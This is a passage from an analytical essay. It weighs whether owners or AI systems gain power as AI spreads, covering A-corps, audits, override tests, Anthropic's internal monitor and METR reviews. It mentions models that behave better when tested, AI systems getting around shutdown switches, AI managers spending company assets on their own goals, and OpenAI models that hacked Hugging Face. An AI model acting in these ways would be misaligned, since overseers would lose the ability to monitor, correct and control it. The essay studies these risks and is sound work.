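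If shares were spread across a whole population, no single holder would own enough to influence the managers, a weakness that Berle and Means found in large companies. A state fund could vote as one large shareholder, and Trammell and Ho accept that it might give citizens more control in this respect. But people would then depend on whoever ran the fund. And if the AI-power view is right, votes by individuals or by a fund may do little to direct a company that nobody understands. A shutdown switch might still work on such a company if its systems had not found a way around it and people could do without what the company produced.

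### A public owner under the same pressure

If the city buys the retailer, or the packers turn it into a cooperative, the new owners may choose steadier shifts and share the profits, which would meet much of what political-economy critics ask for. But nine rivals still have agents that change prices all day. If the new owners insist on checking every price, the retailer loses customers just as it would have under the old ones. State ownership also didn't keep labor-eliminating technology out of the Kongsberg weapons factory, which the state already owned when Noble found it full of equipment designed to eliminate workers.

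Public ownership can relieve this pressure if it covers the whole market. Suppose each of the ten retailers earns £10 million a year with human oversight. If one drops oversight, its profit rises to £15 million, while the other nine's combined profit falls by £6 million. A city that owns only that retailer gains £5 million. A national fund that owns all ten sees its total profit fall from £100 million to £99 million, so it should vote to keep oversight.

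The fund would discourage rivals from taking one another's customers, which competition law normally forbids. Shoppers might pay more, and a foreign retailer outside the fund could still undercut all ten. The fund's managers would gain power over a whole industry. A public owner can remove the pressure to delegate only by controlling so much of the market that it would worry anyone who fears concentrated power.

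### Companies run by AI

When thousands of short-lived AI agents work together, a victim may not be able to tell which of them caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, without which its actions would have no legal effect. The AI manager with the main key could give other agents limited permissions, such as approving purchases of up to $100. After an accident, investigators could trace a permission back to the A-corp and its human owner. The article proposes that the law should eventually require agents that take important public actions to register through an A-corp, and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

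The company's property is also meant to give the AI a reason to avoid damages. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and damages would use them up.

A political-economy critic might worry that owners would use the A-corp to avoid liability, because they normally stand to lose only what they invested. The article answers that courts can make owners pay personally when those owners commit fraud or leave the company with too little money to cover its debts, and it urges courts to be strict.

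The article also considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. It replies that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the proceeds, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. But this reply assumes voters keep their influence, which is the point in dispute.

Other parts of the proposal strengthen the objection. The article predicts that the A-corps that survive will pursue goals that generally match those of their AI managers. It also says a human owner might reasonably let successful managers spend some of the company's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Millidge's argument that small losses to AI could add up over time depends on AI systems having their own property, and this arrangement would come close to that. The owner could still take all the assets and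 close the company, but would have little reason to while it was making him rich.

A government could adopt the register without the rest. Tracing every AI agent to a responsible person would help under either diagnosis, and it does not require companies that AI systems manage for themselves.

### What both sides can support

Some measures are useful whoever is gaining power, because they help people find out what is happening or challenge it. Outside audits, for example, can help a critic learn whether hiring software discriminates and a gradual-disempowerment theorist learn whether the employer can still overrule it. The European directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. But an audit can miss whatever the auditor did not look for, as when a supplier checked only its pooled hiring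 results and found no bias. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and a system can pass every test while the firm loses the staff who could take over its work.

Incident reporting lets regulators notice failures that happen at several companies. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, according to ITPro. This works for a break-in or a crash, but gradual disempowerment may involve no single event that anyone would report. The kettle supplier's monthly price rises of 2.9 per cent would not have appeared in such a register. Another new Californian law covers part of this gap from January 2027. Notices of mass layoffs caused largely by automation must then list the jobs lost, the tasks automated and the kind of technology used, according to National Law Review. This is much more detail than New York's tick box provides, but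 the law doesn't cover posts that a company never refills.

Whistleblower protection helps both an engineer who discovers a hidden loyalty and a manager who has been told to approve dismissals without reading them. But it depends on people inside the organisation noticing problems and reporting them, and a tax office that has replaced its clerks with software no longer has anyone to do this.

A right to contest decisions lets the person affected make someone else review them. The European directive strengthens this right by letting courts order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. But the reviewer may still rely on the software that produced the decision, and the right covers only people who have been the subject of a decision. A packer could ask why she lost her Sunday shift, but someone who would have become a buyer ten years earlier has no decision to contest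 if the retailer no longer hires buyers.

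## What evidence would tell the two diagnoses apart?

Most of the figures people watch as AI spreads cannot show whether AI systems or their owners are gaining power, because both diagnoses predict that workers' share of income will fall, AI companies will grow richer and software will make more decisions. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If that share fell to 40 per cent, workers would have lost a great deal of leverage, but the figure would not show whether shareholders still directed the companies that had stopped paying wages.

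The two views predict different results when an owner tries to reverse a decision that AI has made. Suppose the retailer's chief executive orders the agent to change prices only once a day. If the owner-power view is right, prices become steadier, profit perhaps falls a little, and the company carries on. If the AI-power view is right, the order has no effect, or it costs so much that she withdraws it within a month. She gives no such order in an ordinary year, so observing one doesn't help us tell which view is right.

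### Counting the work AI does

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how much of its work it has handed to AI. Its R&D Automation Index grades research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

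A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including office chat messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

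Two versions of Claude can make the same mistake. If an engineer works out how to solve a problem over lunch and then types a short instruction, the written record shows Claude doing nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company could ask staff to grade a few hundred of their own tasks, chosen at random, without seeing Claude's grades, but staff may not be much more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. In the autumn, staff who used the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian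 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores grew only 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before. Productivity and benchmark growth are different measures, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the staff's estimate.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also overstate the change. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, and many tasks may have been just below that level in February.

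Even a perfect index would measure delegation, which is different from loss of control. A company could let AI lead all its research and still redirect it with a single instruction, while another could delegate only a quarter of its research and be unable to take it back.

Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose have the same limitation, because they would show how far AI had replaced people but not who was in control. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content AI creates and how deep people's relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in policy, legal processes and security forces, and using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand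 it. They also suggest measuring whether traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, which comes closer to measuring control. One can ask a similar question about owners in at least five ways.

### Can owners take a decision back?

The most direct test is how often owners succeed when they try to override AI, and how much they lose by doing so. If owners hold the power, overrides should keep working as AI improves, with losses the owners can bear. If the AI systems hold it, overrides may work at first, but the losses should grow until owners stop trying.

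About 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people, so software does nearly all the checking. These figures show that the company can stop single actions, but not that its managers could change what the agents are working towards. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to reset goals as part of control, so by their definition being able to block actions is not enough.

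Ghaffary reports a larger override in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a start-up. The company could still stop the work and accept the delay, as the owner-power view predicts.

Records of overrides can make owners look more powerful than they are, because owners mostly attempt the ones they expect to work. If a chief executive attempts 50 overrides and 48 succeed, her success rate is 96 per cent. If she wanted another 150 but thought the company couldn't afford them, she got her way in only 48 cases out of 200, or 24 per cent. Auditors could avoid this problem by picking one of the retailer's product lines at random every three months, switching off the agent for that line, and having people run it for a week. The company would then publish what the week cost.

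### Do owners get what they asked for?

An owner who comes to want whatever the agent delivers can also lose control without wanting to override the agent. The second test therefore compares outcomes with wishes the owner wrote down beforehand.

Cases in which owners change their minds are more informative than cases in which a limit holds. Suppose shareholders decide in January that no supplier may provide more than a fifth of the stock. If purchases are within that limit in December, that may be luck. But if the shareholders lower the limit to a tenth, they control that part of the business only if purchases follow, and not if purchases stay at a fifth while the AI agent that does the buying offers a good reason every quarter.

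Some of the necessary methods exist. For a report on how people used Claude in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge from anonymised records how much autonomy users gave it and how well it succeeded. Researchers could apply the same method to companies' records and also ask whether the result matched an earlier instruction, though they would need human graders to check some of the answers.

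*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, comes closest to this test, but it studies users. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when it appeared, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from none to severe on three risks: that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to depend on the user's values. In one pattern, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for the next.

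The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and distorted moral judgement in none. These are probably underestimates, because many people with false beliefs don't know they have them, and people who regret taking advice may not tell the chatbot. Claude again graded its own conversations, and its grades were within one level of a human's more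 than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Users gave riskier conversations more approval than average. These conversations also seem to have become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

The study does not show whether owners are in control, because its subjects are customers, who neither own nor direct Claude, and a single conversation can't show whether an organisation can change course. A political-economy critic could say that Anthropic wins approval with answers that may harm its customers. A gradual-disempowerment theorist could say that people hand over their judgement willingly, and that chief executives may do the same. Researchers could test the suggestion about executives by grading conversations in which they ask AI about company decisions, then checking whether they still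 pursued the aims they had stated beforehand.

### Do firms that keep people lose ground?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that give it up, perhaps until they can't compete at all. If the owner-power view is right, an owner who wants oversight can afford it, even if it is expensive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic because Claude writes so much. A rival that dropped those reviews would work faster but might release more faulty software, so researchers need to compare the overall performance of companies with and without human review.

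Eight hundred retailers could be enough for such a study. Suppose annual growth varies between retailers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and researchers compare 400 that keep human buyers with 400 that don't. Chance alone would typically put the two averages about 1.4 points apart, so the study would almost certainly detect a real gap of 5 points but would probably miss a gap of 1 point. In the earlier example, cautious owners lost their majority in about 50 years with a 5-point gap and in more than 240 with a 1-point gap. A gap too small for this study to detect would therefore leave owners a long time to respond.

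Firms choose whether to keep people, which is harder to allow for. A successful retailer may keep its buyers because it can afford them, and a struggling one may dismiss them to save money. Human oversight would then look better for business than it is. A chain with 40 shops could keep human buyers in 20 chosen at random, but this would show the effect on a shop's sales, not on a company's survival.

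### Can leaders stop together?

Davidson argues that the few dozen people who lead in AI could agree to slow down if they saw disaster coming. In September 2026 some of them said they wanted to. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Eight weeks after the call, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

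The contrast is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that leaders can't stop. METR's estimate covers progress since October 2025, most of it before Amodei's essay, and he had asked the whole industry to slow down, not just Anthropic. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. A gradual-disempowerment theorist would see this as the competitive trap the theory describes. A critic could reply that the company was about to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and so had a financial motive to keep going.

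Telling the two diagnoses apart would require knowing what leaders want before seeing what they do. Each leader could give an independent body a signed promise to halve his company's training that takes effect only once every major rival has signed. A leader who refused would show that he did not want to stop on those terms, and critics could fairly hold him responsible. If everyone signed and inspectors confirmed the cut, the leaders would have shown that they could stop. If everyone signed but training continued because nobody dared to go first, that would be strong evidence for the AI-power view. Inspectors would need access like METR's, which included test scores for unreleased models.

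### Who ends up with the money?

If owners keep control, identifiable people should receive the gains from AI and be able to spend them. If owners lose control, more of the gains should stay in companies, with nobody able to withdraw them. Shareholder registers and tax records show who is entitled to the money. But statistics that divide income between labour and capital count whatever AI earns as capital income, and capital has owners on paper even if they have lost control. The separate category for AI that Kulveit and colleagues propose would help if someone could work out what belonged in it.

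Suppose the retailer earns £100 million and its agent reinvests £95 million of that in warehouses and computers. The shareholders own all of it. If they voted to pay themselves £50 million, what happened next would test whether they or the agent controlled the money. Regulators could record what happens after such votes at many companies.

If owners failed, that would be strong evidence that they had lost control, but success would be weaker evidence that they had kept it. Owners who succeeded might still be like the kings in Duvenaud's comparison, who receive a small surplus while other people make the decisions.

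### Evidence that comes too late

All five tests are easiest to carry out when their results matter least. An owner who still employs experienced buyers can switch off an agent without much disruption, but this proves little. The decisive test may come when the agent runs the whole company and something has gone badly wrong, and if the override fails then, the owner may not be able to try again.

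Suppose it would cost the retailer £1 million to take back control today, the cost doubles every six months, and the company can't survive a loss of more than £10 million. An annual drill would find a cost of £4 million after one year, which looks safe, and £16 million after two, which the company couldn't survive. Drills every three months would give six readings before the cost passed £10 million at about 20 months. These would be enough to show the doubling, but the owner would have to act on a forecast while the company still seemed healthy.

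Evidence can come late even when outsiders have unusually good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

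The public also saw only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

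### How far should a result move anyone?

The decisive evidence may come too late, so people have to judge by earlier signs. A sign should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than the other. The table shows how four signs might change the estimates of two people, one who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that owners would lose control of very capable AI and one who starts at 50 per cent.

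| Sign | Likelihood if the AI-power view is right, compared with the owner-power view | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income falls | The same | 20% | 50% |
| AI leads much more of a company's research | 1.2 times | 23% | 55% |
| Override drills at many firms cost twice as much each year | 4 times | 50% | 80% |
| Several large firms take major functions back from AI and keep their customers | One third | 8% | 25% |

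The likelihoods in the table are guesses, because nobody has measured them. The last sign should count for much less while AI is still weak, since under both views owners should then be able to take functions back. Similar results also should not always count separately. If ten retailers rent the same agent and all fail to override it, their failures are closer to one result than ten.

How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate of roughly double should have changed his mind a good deal. Zvi had expected something like it and changed his mind only slightly. The estimate is mostly evidence about how likely very capable AI is to arrive, which is a separate question from how likely owners would be to lose control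 of it.

Each side could explain away an unwelcome result. If an override fails, a critic can say that the owner didn't really want it, or that power has passed to the agent's supplier, who is also an owner. If an override succeeds, a theorist can say that the decision was unimportant, or that AI isn't capable enough yet. Any of these may be true in a particular case. Recording the owner's wishes beforehand would help test the critic's first reply, and asking the supplier to make the change would test the second. If the supplier can make it, one owner has lost power to another, but if it can't, the critic needs a different explanation.

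Theorists who reply that it is too early to see owners lose control could make that reply testable by predicting how capable AI must be before overrides start to fail, and how much owners would lose by overriding it at that point. Without such a prediction, they could say "not yet" every time an override succeeded. But if AI had run most large companies for 20 years and owners were still changing those companies' course whenever they liked, it would be hard to keep believing that the owners had lost control.
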